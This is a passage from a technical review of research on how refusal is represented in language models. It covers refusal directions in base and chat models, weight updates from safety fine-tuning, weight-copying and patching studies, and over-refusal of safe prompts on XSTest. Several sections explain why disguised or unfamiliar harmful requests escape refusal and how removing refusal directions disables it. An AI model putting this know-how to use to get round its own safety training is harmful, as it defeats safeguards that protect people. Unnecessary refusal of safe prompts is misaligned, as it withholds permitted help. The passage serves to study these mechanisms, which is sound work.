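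A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that both models refuse when the same component q appears in their activations, and that q is fully present before a refusal and absent otherwise. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, style and harmfulness; call these other differences h₁ in the base model and h₂ in the chat model. The Llama 3.1 base model refused 21% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, and the Instruct model 98% and 0%, so

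r(base) = h₁ + 0.20q

r(chat) = h₂ + 0.98q

Adding the chat direction to either model contributes nearly five times as much q as adding the base direction. If h₁, h₂ and q are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.14. Removing the chat direction from a base activation made up of h₁ and q deletes about half of q, while removing the base direction from a chat activation made up of h₂ and q deletes about 4%. Even in the base model, removing the base direction deletes only 23% of q, which would explain why removing it had so little effect there.

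The weak point is the assumption that both models share q, which probably holds better for some models than for others. Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer from chat to base models in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which supports the assumption. Du and colleagues relied on those results instead of testing transfer in Llama 3.1. The assumption appears to fail for LLaMA 1. That model refused about half of the harmful requests, so its refusal direction should have contained a good deal of q, but removing the direction did not stop refusals in either LLaMA 1 or Vicuna.

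Two other differences favour transfer from chat to base. First, Kissane and colleagues could tune the strength of the direction they added, whereas Du and colleagues added theirs at its original length and so could not scale up a direction that contained little q. Strength makes no difference when a direction is removed. Second, a base model has no strong tendency to answer every harmless request, so a small change to its activations may be enough to make it refuse. This would explain why adding the Llama base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts but the Instruct model only 8%.

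The SFT model, however, refused 85% of harmless prompts under the same base direction. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left it prone to refusing and that DPO later reduced this in the Instruct model. But the Instruct model was not trained from this SFT model, so comparing the two models cannot isolate DPO's effect.

### A capacity without a dependable trigger

Even Pythia can refuse when given the right prompt, but it lacks a dependable trigger for refusal. With such a trigger, a harmful request would be enough to cause a refusal across different wordings and settings, and a harmless request would not cause one. Pythia's refusals depend heavily on framing, since adding a short description of an assistant raised its refusal rate from 13% to 100% on the same requests.

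Greedy decoding makes base models appear to refuse more reliably than they do. It always picks the most probable next token, so a model refuses whenever the first word of a refusal is the most probable, whether that probability is 30% or 99%. With random sampling, a model that gives that word a 30% probability would usually begin differently. The gap between 48% and 90% may therefore understate how much more firmly chat models refuse.

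Base models are fairly selective about what they refuse. Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. The base model refused only 0.8% of the 250 safe prompts, so alarming words alone rarely set off a refusal. But it also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the 200 unsafe ones. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the model still answered 50.5% of the unsafe prompts harmfully, and it now refused 18.8% of the safe ones. On HarmBench, where the requests are openly harmful, the same training cut harmful answers from 50% to 17%. Fine-tuning made refusal much more frequent, but on XSTest a good part of the increase came from refusing safe prompts.

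## The change that safety fine-tuning makes to the weights

Safety fine-tuning makes refusal more frequent by changing a model's weights, and researchers can isolate the change by subtraction. If W₀ is a weight matrix after instruction tuning and W₁ is the same matrix after safety fine-tuning, the update is

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) investigated what this update adds to the activations and which inputs it affects. They trained very small transformers on an artificial language so that they could control exactly which instructions were safe, unsafe or disguised. They then checked some of their results on Llama models.

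### An artificial language with unsafe instructions

Jain and colleagues treat an instruction as a task applied to an object. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on both. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not.

In their language, an object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates it by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols, according to fixed rules and probabilities, until none can be replaced. A task is a token that stands for a substitution, in which every symbol has exactly one replacement. Each instruction contains two tasks, and the correct answer is the string produced by applying both in turn. The same task token can stand for different substitutions in the four grammars the researchers used, so the model has to infer from the object which one applies.

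To define harm, the researchers divided the grammar's branches into mostly safe and mostly unsafe ones. Eight of the ten tasks are safe with an object from a mostly safe branch, but only two are safe with an object from a mostly unsafe branch. Those two are safe with every object, and two others are unsafe with every object, so the model has to consider task and object together for the other six. The correct response to an unsafe instruction is a string of identical "null" tokens, which stands in for a refusal.

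The models had about three million parameters and six layers. They learned the grammar and the tasks over 100,000 training steps and then went through 10,000 steps of safety fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, nothing in their training marked any combinations as unsafe. Real language models, by contrast, start safety training with a representation of harm learned from human text. The toy models can therefore show how training attaches a refusal to a class of inputs, but not whether it reuses an existing representation of harm.

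### Three training objectives

Each training example has a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For a safe instruction, y⁺ is the correct string and y⁻ is the string of nulls. For an unsafe one, they swap places. Jain and colleagues compared three losses, where ℓ(y) is −log π(y | x), the usual loss for a response:

- Supervised fine-tuning: ℓ(y⁺)
- Unlearning: ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻)
- DPO: −log σ( β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)] )

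Here ℓ₀ is the loss of the instruction-tuned model. ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺) is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of y⁺, so the objective is ordinary DPO with a separate constant, γ, for the rejected response. At the higher of two learning rates, the researchers set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.01, which gave the rejected response a tenth of the preferred response's weight. Unlearning also pushes the model away from y⁻, but without a reference model.

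All three methods appeared to work. The models carried out at least 98.6% of safe instructions correctly and answered at least 99.6% of unsafe ones with nulls. The methods' results differed when the researchers disguised unsafe instructions in three ways. They paired a safe task with an unsafe one, mixed symbols from safe and unsafe branches in one object, or used two task tokens that were missing from the safety data but meant the same as familiar ones. The last case resembles a request in a language that safety training did not cover. The table shows how accurately the models trained at the higher learning rate carried out the instructions.

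| Objective | Plain unsafe | Mixed tasks | Mixed objects | Unfamiliar task token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The first column looks inconsistent with the near-perfect refusal rates, but the two results would be compatible if this test supplied the correct earlier symbols at each position, so the model only had to continue a task already under way. On that reading, supervised training taught the model to begin a refusal but left it fairly likely to continue an unsafe answer.

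Training against the rejected response helped a lot with mixed tasks but hardly at all with the other two disguises. The mixed inputs are somewhat ambiguous, since half of each is harmless and the safety data contained no such mixtures.

### What a matrix can receive and produce

To describe the update, Jain and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

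W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that amount of uᵢ to the output. The vᵢ are input directions at right angles to one another, and the uᵢ are output directions at right angles to one another. They define four spaces:

- The row space contains the input directions that affect the output. The vᵢ with non-zero σᵢ span it.
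- The null space contains the inputs that W maps to zero.
- The column space contains every output that W can produce. The uᵢ with non-zero σᵢ span it.
- The left null space contains the output directions at right angles to everything W can produce.

For example, let W₀ be diag(1, 1, 0), which copies the first two coordinates of the input and sets the third to zero. Let ΔW add five times the second input coordinate to the third output coordinate. The row space of ΔW is then the second axis, and its column space is the third axis, where W₀'s output is always zero.

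| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Unsafe: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 3) |
| Disguised: (0.99, 0.14, 0) | (0.99, 0.14, 0) | (0.99, 0.14, 0.7) |

The update does not change the output for the safe input. For the unsafe input, it adds a large new component to the original output, and later layers could use this component to produce a refusal. For the disguised input, the component it adds to the original output is less than a quarter as large.

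This last point conflicts with the abstract by Jain and colleagues, which describes safety fine-tuning as changing the weights to "align unsafe inputs into its weights' null space". Taken literally, this means that the matrix maps unsafe inputs to zero, discarding the information in them. But the measurement concerns the left null space, which contains outputs. It shows that the update adds something the old matrix could not produce, as in the example, not that the model stops processing the request. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) repeats the abstract's description of the study.

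The two spaces are easy to confuse in the example because both lie along the third axis, but they cannot coincide in the toy model's first MLP matrix, which takes 192 numbers and produces 768. The distinction also matters for how easily refusal can be undone. If training had erased information about unsafe requests, a model would have to relearn it before it could answer them, whereas an added component only has to shrink or lose its effect for refusal to fail.

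### Where the update writes and which inputs it affects

Jain and colleagues focused on the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. For each main output direction of ΔW, they calculated the sine of its angle to the column space of W₀. The sine is 0 if the old matrix could already produce that direction and 1 if it could produce no part of it. All three kinds of safety training gave high values that rose as training went on.

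Even a random direction would have a high sine, about √(1 − 192/768), or 0.87, because the old matrix can reach at most 192 of its 768 output dimensions. A control model that received further instruction training without any refusals is a more informative comparison. Much less of its update lay outside the old column space, so the effect seems to come from learning to refuse.

The check on Llama 2 had no such control. Meta released no version with instruction tuning alone, so Jain and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's. The resulting update includes everything that post-training changed. They again found large angles, but in Llama-2 7B this kind of matrix maps 4,096 dimensions to 11,008, so even a random direction would have a large angle, with a sine of about 0.79. The Llama result is consistent with the toy model but adds little evidence that safety training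 in particular causes the pattern.

The evidence about inputs is more direct. The researchers took the activation a that enters the matrix at the last token of the object, scaled it to length one, and calculated σᵢ(vᵢ·a) for each of the update's main input directions. These numbers determine how strongly the update acts on an input. A few were large for unsafe inputs, while all were close to zero for safe ones. The contrast was greater with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. The shape of the matrix cannot explain the difference between safe and unsafe inputs, because the comparison applies the same update to both.

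Fine-tuning can produce an update with a few strong directions even when the data has nothing to do with safety, so these directions alone are not evidence of safety training. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained a small Qwen model on several kinds of data and measured how much of each update's squared size lay in its strongest direction. The average was 4.2% for instructions, 4.0% for Wikipedia and 3.8% for code, compared with 0.6% for random noise. It was 5.8% for DPO and 5.7% for DPO with half the preference labels swapped at random. The highest was 9.0%, for Wikipedia text with scrambled word order. To show that a safety update is specialised, researchers therefore need to examine which inputs its strong directions respond to.

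How much an update overlaps with the original weights also depends on the training method. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, gave chat models further refusal training and compared the strongest input directions of the update with those of the original weights. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 with LoRA but above 0.4 with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The highest of the thousands of similarities they compared would be around 0.06 by chance alone. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also reports slightly less overlap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, in both input and output directions.

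Full fine-tuning and LoRA both produced strong refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning on safety data lowered the success rate of one set of attacks from 40% to 0.05%, and LoRA lowered it to 7.8%. Full fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 71.2% to 60.4%, while LoRA lowered it by only one point. An update can evidently teach refusal while relying on input directions that the old weights already use heavily. Jain and colleagues measured output directions, so their result is compatible with this one. In the worked example, ΔW takes its input from a coordinate that W₀ also uses and writes to one that W₀ cannot write to.

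### A separate cluster for unsafe inputs

If the update adds a new component only to unsafe inputs, their activations should move away from those of safe inputs. To test this, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for each group to get two centres, μ(safe) and μ(unsafe), and then compared each activation's distance from the two:

τ = |a − μ(unsafe)| − |a − μ(safe)|

The value is positive for an activation nearer the safe centre and negative for one nearer the unsafe centre. After safety fine-tuning, the two groups formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. The gap was wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised fine-tuning, and wider at the higher learning rate. The clusters were also separate in Llama-2 7B chat and Llama-3 8B chat, but not in the Llama-2 base model.

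Linear probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in base models. This is compatible with a base model having no clusters, because τ mostly reflects large differences. Suppose the two centres are 1 unit apart and a typical activation lies 10 units from its own centre, perpendicular to the line joining the centres. For a safe input, τ is then √101 − 10, or about 0.05, which would look like no separation on a graph. A probe could still classify every input correctly by its position along that line. The Llama result therefore fits a model that already represents the distinction weakly and separates the groups much further after post-training.

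It is hard to say what the Llama clusters represent because the safe and unsafe prompts differ in vocabulary as well as in harm, so some of the separation could come from the words. Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short combinations of task and object and used GPT-4 to extend them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. Their safe examples include composing music and teaching French, and their unsafe examples include hijacking airplanes and stealing money.

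In the toy model, training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. Jain and colleagues computed each cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how its members vary around their centre. The sum of the matrix's singular values, or nuclear norm, is the total variance. In the sixth layer of the DPO model, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. The spread of the safe cluster hardly changed during training.

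The worked example suggests why a single direction accounts for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs. Unsafe inputs with second coordinates between 0.5 and 0.7 would gain between 2.5 and 3.5 in the third coordinate, so the update would turn small differences among them into large ones along one axis. This direction may differ from the refusal direction, which is a difference between group averages. The two would coincide if one added component caused both, but the covariance cannot establish that.

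### Making the update larger or smaller

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of the update by changing its size. They replaced each matrix with

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

so that α = 0 gives the instruction-tuned model, α = 1 gives the safety-tuned one, and higher values go beyond what training did. As α rose from 0 to 1.5, the clusters moved further apart in both the toy model and Llama 2. In the toy model trained by supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 made disguised inputs less successful, with little loss of accuracy on safe ones. The DPO and unlearning models did not show this improvement.

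The worked example shows why a larger update can help, but only up to a point. Suppose later layers refuse whenever the third coordinate exceeds 2. At α = 0.5 the unsafe input gains only 1.5, so the model answers it, and at α = 1 it gains 3 and the model refuses. The disguised input gains 0.7α, so the model would not refuse it until α reached about 2.9. A harmless request that slightly resembles an unsafe one, such as (0.95, 0.3, 0), gains 1.5α, so the model would refuse it at about α = 1.3. Scaling up the update would therefore make the model refuse harmless requests like this one long before it refused the disguised input.

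Others have scaled up updates in full-sized models. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) assumes that a better-aligned model lies further along the line from the initial weights to the preference-trained ones. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling up the update helps refusal survive further training. They trained Llama-2 7B with DPO, took the six strongest output directions of each matrix's update, and added that part of the update again at 1.25 times its original size. They then fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Afterwards, 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 52% without the added part. This suggests that the size of the update affects how well refusal survives in a real model. But they measured attacks after further training, so the result doesn't show whether a larger update also helps the model recognise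 disguised requests.

### Why disguised inputs escape

The toy models largely failed to refuse disguised instructions because the update changed the activations from these inputs about as little as it changed those from safe inputs. The activations from disguised instructions had little overlap with the update's main input directions. They ended up near the safe cluster, and the models carried out the task. Jain and colleagues also appended one to ten artificial vectors, optimised to prevent refusal, to unsafe inputs. The more vectors they used, the closer the activations moved to the safe cluster.

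This explanation is partly built into the analysis, because the researchers looked only at disguises that had succeeded. Any input that the model answers must differ internally from one that it refuses by the time the model produces its first output token. It is more informative that the difference already appears in the activations entering the updated matrix, because this means the failure began before the matrix was applied and the update had little to act on.

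It is less clear whether the toy model failed to recognise these inputs as unsafe or recognised them and still did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues could tell these cases apart in chat models by comparing the end of the request with the end of the template. The toy model has no template, so it has to both recognise harm and prepare its answer at the last token of the object, and measurements at that token cannot separate the two.

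Safety fine-tuning also made the model less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity as the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the input. A small gradient means that a slight change to the input barely affects the score. Sensitivity for unsafe inputs fell most with DPO and unlearning, and the researchers argue that this reduction makes a model harder to attack.

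Part of the reduction in sensitivity probably comes from the task, because every unsafe input has the same correct response and its details matter less. Low sensitivity also protects the model only near inputs it already refuses. This fits the results in the table, where DPO and unlearning resisted mixed tasks much better than supervised fine-tuning but failed almost completely on unfamiliar task tokens, which may have produced activations far from any in the safety data.

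### From a toy model to a real one

In their NeurIPS slides, Jain and colleagues describe the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses" and note that they verified only some of their claims on Llama. This description fits the toy model, which shows that three different objectives can all produce an update that acts selectively on unsafe inputs and adds a new component to them. A real model might use the same mechanism, but it could also refuse by strengthening connections it already has. The toy model cannot do this because it has no prior representation of harm.

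Jain and colleagues focused on the last two layers because the clusters were clearest there. But each layer passes its output to the next, so a change to the weights in an early layer can have its most visible effect much later.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found the relevant weights more directly by moving them from one model to another. Their main pair was a 28-layer reasoning model from DeepSeek and a version of it with added safety training. This pair isolates a safety update better than Llama 2 and its chat model do. They selected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. Copying only the MLP weights from the safety-trained model into the original made it refuse 61 of these requests, while copying only the attention weights made it refuse 8. This result supports the decision to study MLPs, although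 the MLPs in this architecture have about seven times as many weights as the attention modules, which may explain some of the difference.

The results on depth give less support to focusing on late layers. Copying all the weights of the last five layers produced 8 refusals, no more than copying the first five or the middle five. Copying the second half of the network produced 44 refusals, and copying the first half produced 24. When Zong and colleagues copied MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, with 13 refusals. A second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, gave even less support to focusing on late layers. On three sets of 30 harmful requests, copying the first half of the network produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals, copying the second half produced 0, 2 and 0, and copying the last five layers produced none.

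The last two layers make up a third of the toy model, so they correspond most closely to roughly the last nine layers of a 28-layer network. Later layers could therefore still play an important role given the DeepSeek result, but the Llama result is hard to reconcile with a mechanism confined to them. Copying can also understate a layer's importance, because the new weights in a late layer may do little without signals that only the updated early layers produce.

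*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that its safety training changed the deeper layers most and left the final matrix of each MLP fairly stable. But the size of a weight change does not show how much it affects refusal, because a small change that acts on the right inputs can have more effect than a large one.

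## How post-training connects recognition to refusal

Copying weights from one model to another shows which changes transfer refusal, but not how a harmful request leads to a refusal. Recognising a subject does not determine how a model responds. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes four chat models answering politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Linear probes detected the sensitive topics with 94% to 99% accuracy in all four, yet 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers contained propaganda, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls the learned link between detecting a concept and responding to it "routing".

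Weng and colleagues studied the link between recognizing harm and refusing in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each attention and MLP module, they measured how much information about harm its output contains and how far that output pushes the model towards refusing.

### The refusal writing score

The measurements use 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. In the chat models, Weng and colleagues took them at the position that determines the first word of the answer. At any point in the network, they calculate a refusal evidence score from the residual stream vector h:

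E(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z is the logit, or raw score, that the output layer would give a word if the network stopped at that point. The first sum covers eight refusal words, such as "I", "sorry" and "cannot", and the second covers eight compliance words, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". A word's probability is proportional to exp(z), so E is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' total probability to the compliance words' total probability.

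A module's refusal writing score is E just after the module adds its output minus E just before. To test whether the module responds to harm, Weng and colleagues subtract its average score on harmless requests from its average score on harmful ones. The made-up logits below show the calculation for one MLP, with only two words in each list.

| Request | Point | "I" | "cannot" | "Sure" | "Here" | E |
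|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before the MLP | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Harmful | After the MLP | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | Before the MLP | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless | After the MLP | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | −1.5 |

In the top row, E is log(e² + e¹) − log(e³ + e²) = 2.31 − 3.31 = −1, so the refusal words are about 0.37 times as probable as the compliance words. After the MLP, they are about 12 times as probable as the compliance words. The MLP's writing score is 3.5 for the harmful request and −0.5 for the harmless one, a gap of 4. If the MLP had added 3.5 to both, the gap would be zero, because it would have made the model more likely to refuse regardless of the request.

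Each score is the change in E between two successive states, so the scores of all the modules sum to the total change in E from the bottom of the network to the top. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps sum to 12.3 for the MLPs and to almost zero for the attention modules. By this measure, the MLPs account for nearly all the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the model's readiness to refuse.

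### What changes after post-training

Post-training changed recognition little. Weng and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of every attention and MLP module to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using 70 pairs of requests for training and 30 for testing. The AUROC, averaged over the layers, did not systematically rise from base to chat models for either kind of module. In all 36 models, probes on attention outputs distinguished the requests better than probes on MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. Adding the attention outputs to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the stream, while adding the MLP outputs made almost no difference.

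The architecture partly guarantees this last result. In a chat model, the final template token is the same for every request, so the vector at that position contains no information about the request until attention moves some there. An MLP can only transform what is already at that position. Early attention would therefore improve the separation in any chat model that recognises harm there. The architecture doesn't explain why the probes did no better after post-training.

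Post-training did change refusal writing. The summed gap rose in all 18 pairs for MLPs but in only 12 for attention, and the MLP total was larger in every chat model. The MLPs also offset each other less. Some modules have negative gaps, meaning they promote refusal less for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The MLPs' negative gaps amounted to 78% of their positive gaps in the base models and 32% after post-training.

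Larger MLP outputs could produce higher scores without favouring refusal in particular. To check this, Weng and colleagues repeated the calculation with 16 pairs of control lists of random tokens. They divided the positive writing for the refusal and compliance lists by the median for the controls. Post-training raised this ratio, the specificity, from 1.10 to 4.20 for MLPs and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention. MLPs thus favoured refusal words hardly more than random ones in the base models, but much more after post-training.

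The writing also seemed to shift towards the later layers. The median share of positive MLP writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% in the base models, about what an even spread would give, to 64% in the chat models.

### How much depends on the measurement

The scores depend on a word list that suits chat models. A base model that refuses bluntly or in unusual words scores lower, which could exaggerate the effect of post-training. Weng and colleagues therefore tested three other lists on three models. One used only "I" for refusal, and the other two used words that distinguished each model's refusals from its other answers. MLP writing was higher in the chat model than in the base model in all 12 combinations of model and list, and it exceeded attention writing in 11. The increase therefore does not depend on one list, although all the lists still reflect how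 chat models refuse.

A harder problem is that the method applies the output layer to vectors from the middle of the network. A middle layer may already determine whether the model will refuse, but encode this in a form that doesn't affect word scores until a later layer converts it. The method then attributes the result entirely to the later layer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the MLP neurons whose activations changed most in safety training. While the model from before safety training generated answers, they replaced the activations of about 5% of its neurons with those from the safety-trained model. This restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score, whereas doing the same with random neurons had no effect. However, the most important of these neurons promote words unrelated to safety.

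Frank found a similar case among the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention module. In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output. When Frank switched it off, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. The effects were small, but selecting heads by direct contribution would have missed this one. Frank also attributes only about 23% of the direct contribution to MLPs. The model refused only nine of the 120 prompts, which concerned Chinese political censorship, so this figure mostly describes something other than refusal, even though it seems to contradict Weng and colleagues.

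The main comparison also measured base and chat models differently. Chat models received their own template, while the base models' scores came from the last token of the input. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text ending in "Assistant response:" and measuring at the final colon.

| Model pair | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, chat | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, chat |
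|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing rose in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2. Using plain text may understate the increase, because chat models learn to refuse within their own template, and Zhao and colleagues found that they refuse less without it. The shift towards late layers mostly disappeared: the share in the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs, and its median went from 29% to 33%, compared with 23% to 64% in the main test. Post-training therefore fairly clearly strengthens MLP writing. The concentration in late layers seems specific to chat models answering in their usual format, although Qwen2.5 had it before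 post-training.

### From attention to MLPs

None of these measurements shows that recognition in the attention modules causes the writing in the MLPs. Weng and colleagues tested for this causal link by patching, or replacing part of a model's computation on one request with the same part from another. They ran the model on a harmful request, saved the outputs of a few attention modules, and inserted them while the model processed the matching harmless request. If these outputs carry the recognition of harm, the model should become more likely to refuse the harmless request.

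They then repeated the patch but reset several later MLPs to their outputs on the unmodified harmless request. If the attention outputs act through these MLPs, resetting the MLPs should cancel the patch's effect. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused, with reasoning switched off where the model supports it.

| Model | Unmodified | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs reset |
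|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, resetting the MLPs undid most of the new refusals and removed 64% to 82% of the change in the final refusal evidence score. The reverse patch, from harmless to harmful requests, had weaker effects. In Gemma 4, this patch raised the number of harmful requests answered from 4 to 22, and resetting the MLPs brought the number back down to 5. In Llama, the patch made almost no difference. Qwen3.5's answers hardly changed under either patch, so the pathway either works differently in that model or runs through other layers.

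Resetting any later module might weaken the patch's effect, so Weng and colleagues compared resetting the MLPs with resetting the attention modules in the same layers. In new pairs of requests, resetting the MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the effect in three models. Resetting the attention modules removed 19% in Gemma 4 and strengthened the effect in the other two. This is good evidence that the influence passes mainly through MLPs.

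The researchers patched layers in the middle of each network. In Llama, they patched attention layers 11 to 13 and MLP layers 14 to 18 of 32, counting from zero. In Qwen3, they patched attention layers 18 to 21 and MLP layers 21 to 23 of 36. As a control, they also reset randomly chosen later MLPs. In Qwen3, resetting MLP layers 32, 33 and 35 removed only 30% of the effect, compared with 65% to 69% for the chosen layers. The experiment therefore links attention more firmly to the middle MLPs than to the late MLPs that produce most of the refusal words.

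A single patch before the answer begins may not restore refusal in every model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Adding a harmfulness direction in one pass did not affect the late layers where refusal appears, but adding it again for every generated token restored much of the refusal.

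### Late writing and mid-network weights

Zong and colleagues also found that MLPs matter more than attention, but their weight-copying experiments point to the middle of the network. They searched for the best combination of MLP weights by copying blocks of four layers, one block at a time, and keeping whichever produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of harmful requests.

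That agreement is weak evidence because each search used only 30 requests and few of them were refused. On one set for the DeepSeek pair, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks at three refusals each. In the Llama pair, no single block produced more than two refusals. On one set none produced any, so a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided the choice. One block was also not enough to produce most of the refusals. In the larger test on the DeepSeek pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, while six blocks together produced 64, slightly more than all seven. The blocks evidently depend on one another, and adding more of the safety-trained weights does not always increase refusals.

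The two studies can both be right about depth because they measure different things. Weng and colleagues measured where refusal becomes visible in the word scores, and Zong and colleagues measured which weight changes are enough to transfer it. Suppose a late MLP can already turn some internal signal into refusal words, but harmful requests rarely produce that signal until post-training changes a middle MLP. The signal doesn't directly affect the word scores, so the middle MLP's writing score stays near zero while the late MLP's score rises. Copying the middle MLP's weights into the model from before post-training would transfer refusal, but copying the late MLP's weights would do nothing because training never changed them.

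The patching results fit this explanation, since the MLPs shown to have the most influence were also in the middle layers. Copying only the middle MLP weights would test it directly, by showing whether refusal writing increases in the late MLPs.

The studies also cover different stages of training. Weng and colleagues compared base models with fully post-trained ones. Zong and colleagues call their starting models "base", but the DeepSeek model had already learned to reason and answer questions. Their DeepSeek results therefore show where extra safety training stores its effect in a model that can already act as an assistant. Ordinary post-training may store its effect elsewhere.

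The importance of MLPs also varies. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse and patched the layers with the largest effects, which were late in the network. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the largest effects under every training method. In Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, a single attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. Frank also reduced refusals in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 33 of 33 harmful requests to 8 by intervening on ten attention heads in different layers. Intervening on one head left 32 refusals. Frank's result is compatible with MLPs writing most of the refusal signal, because blocking attention can stop a refusal by cutting off recognition.

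Chen and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that changing only the MLPs can make a model safer. Their training method only multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by a learned factor, so it could adjust existing neurons but not create new ones. Safety training with this method improved Llama-2 7B's score from −2.4 to −11.8 on a scale where lower means safer. Copying the activations of selected neurons from the trained model into the base model improved the base model's score from 2.2 to −7.2. The experiment shows that rescaling existing neurons can make a model much safer, but it doesn't show which kind of module training would normally change, because the attention weights were fixed.

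### Failures of recognition and failures of writing

If recognition and writing are separate steps, a model can fail at either one. Weng and colleagues gave each request a recognition score from selected attention layers and a writing score from selected MLP layers. Openly harmful requests scored high on both, and ordinary harmless ones scored low.

Among disguised harmful requests, those rewritten to look like another task had the lowest recognition scores and fairly low writing scores, and they succeeded most often. This resembles the toy model of Jain and colleagues, where disguised inputs barely activated the safety update. Other disguises lowered recognition less, but refusal writing was still weak. These are closer to the cases Zhao and colleagues found, where models represented a request as harmful but answered it anyway.

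On XSTest, by contrast, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had higher average recognition and writing scores than those it answered. Their recognition scores were still lower than those of openly harmful requests, so a model can refuse a request without representing it as strongly harmful.

These are averages over groups of requests, and they do not show that a low score caused any particular failure. To test whether the scores help predict and correct mistakes, Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to choose whether to add a reminder to the prompt, and which one, before the model answered. Across eight models, the average of three error rates was 30.3% with both kinds of score, 35.0% with writing scores alone and 38.1% with recognition scores alone. When they reduced each kind to a single number, using both was only about two percentage points better than using writing alone.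 Recognition and writing scores therefore carry partly different information, but much of the benefit came from the layer-by-layer detail.

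## New features or old features in new use: comparing base and chat models

Base models can already refuse, so post-training may only cause harmful requests to activate an existing concept of refusal. It may instead create a concept the base model lacked, such as "a request the assistant must decline".

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart through model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. Most methods use sparse dictionaries, and each method's design tends to favour one of the two answers.

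### One dictionary for two models

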